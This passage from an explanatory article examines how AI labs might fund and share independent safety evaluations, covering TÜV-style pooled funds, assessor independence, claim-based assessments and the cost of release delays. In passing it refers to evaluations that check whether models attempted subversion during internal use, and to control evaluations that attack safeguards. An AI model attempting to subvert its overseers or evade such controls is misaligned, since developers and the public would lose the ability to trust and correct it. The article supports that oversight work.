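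Their main aim is to make assessors independent, since an assessor that relies on a company's fees has a reason to please it. They give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. Anthropic's choice of Accenture has raised the same concern. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

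A fund like this could also help small developers, although Koivula and Tlaie don't present it as a subsidy for them. Suppose two companies each pay $50 million a year and three each pay $9.5 million, for a total of $128.5 million. At $9 million per developer, the fund could pay for evaluations at 14 developers, including nine that contribute nothing.

The fund might still not find enough evaluators. If each of the 14 developers needed 52 person-weeks a year, 14 people working full-time could do the job. If each needed a permanent team of six, like the ones starting at Anthropic and OpenAI, the fund would need 84 people, more than twice METR's staff. A ban on working for two labs at once would make it harder to move evaluators where they were needed.

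Koivula and Tlaie model their proposal on the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The members shared the inspectors and the cost of running the association, but an inspector still had to examine each boiler. Pooled funding for AI could likewise change who pays for an evaluation and keep experienced evaluators employed between jobs, but it wouldn't make one developer's test results valid for another.

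Some developers might join a fund voluntarily if assessors also helped them find expensive bugs. Apollo is sceptical, because developers already have good reasons to look for problems that hold back training, and they know their own systems better than any outsider. Outside evaluators are most useful for finding problems that developers have less incentive to look for, so developers may not want to pay for this work without a rule or a shared commitment.

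### Agreeing on what to check

Developers could also share some of the work of deciding what an evaluation should establish. Apollo Research describes its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published in September 2026, as a framework centred on "claim-based, publicly reported assessments". In a claim-based assessment, the evaluators and the developer agree on specific claims about the developer's AI, and the evaluators look for evidence for and against each. Apollo's work at OpenAI, for example, is built on four claims about subversion.

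Another developer could adopt the same four claims at almost no cost. Evaluators could reuse their plans for collecting evidence, and readers could see which claims each company had supported and which it had left out. But evaluators would have to collect new evidence for each developer, because a search of OpenAI's internal records can show whether OpenAI's models attempted subversion there but provides no evidence about another company's models. The savings are in design and planning, which are a fairly small part of the total cost after a few years.

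Cotra's objection to verification is harder to answer. If nobody yet knows which claims matter, a standard list could make evaluators overlook the most important problem. According to UA.News, Apollo's access at OpenAI is limited to agreed claims, specific models and particular periods. Apollo may therefore be unable to investigate something alarming outside those limits. A developer that knows the claims in advance may also fix only what the evaluators will check.

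One of Apollo's four claims, "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use", is much more specific than the broad assurances that Cotra criticises. A single confirmed attempt would disprove it. Evaluators could check a few shared claims in every assessment and keep part of their time for questions of their own. A six-person team that spent two-thirds of a four-month assessment on the shared claims would have about 35 of its 104 person-weeks left for its own questions.

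If assessments like these became the norm, evaluators could also split the cost of their research among developers. With only one cooperative developer, that developer or the evaluators' donors have to pay for all of it. If the research behind a set of tests costs $5 million (another invented figure), ten developers could pay $500,000 each.

### The cost of waiting

A large developer may care more about delay than about any of these sums. A developer that expects to have the best model for seven weeks would lose 43% of that time if it waited three weeks for an evaluation, which is how long each of METR's monitoring tests took.

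Suppose also that the new model would raise the developer's $50 billion in yearly revenue by 5%. A three-week delay would then cost about $144 million in lost sales, more than 14 times the $10 million evaluation budget. A fund that paid for the evaluators would remove only the smaller cost, so the developer would benefit more from getting results sooner.

Apollo points out that tests of the final checkpoint delay a release because they can't begin until the model is nearly finished. Evaluators can avoid this delay by examining checkpoints and training data during training. If two of the three weeks of work could happen during training, the developer would wait only one week, or 14% of its expected lead. The evaluators would then have to show that their earlier results still held after the last stage of training. For a control evaluation, that would probably mean attacking the safeguards again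 with the finished model, though perhaps for days instead of weeks.

Shared tools could also shorten the wait. A developer with a working test environment and a tested scoring system can start its attacks on the first day. If this cut the evaluation from three weeks to two, the wait would take up 29% of a seven-week lead instead of 43%.

A developer that waits loses ground to competitors only if they don't wait too. If every developer spent three weeks on testing, all their releases would move back by the same amount and the leader would keep its seven-week lead. They would still lose three weeks of income from each new model, but none would gain on the others by skipping the test. A careful leader can't make competitors wait by giving its methods away, because a competitor could accept the methods and still release first. Getting every developer to wait would take an agreement that competitors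 trusted each other to keep, or a law that applied to all of them.
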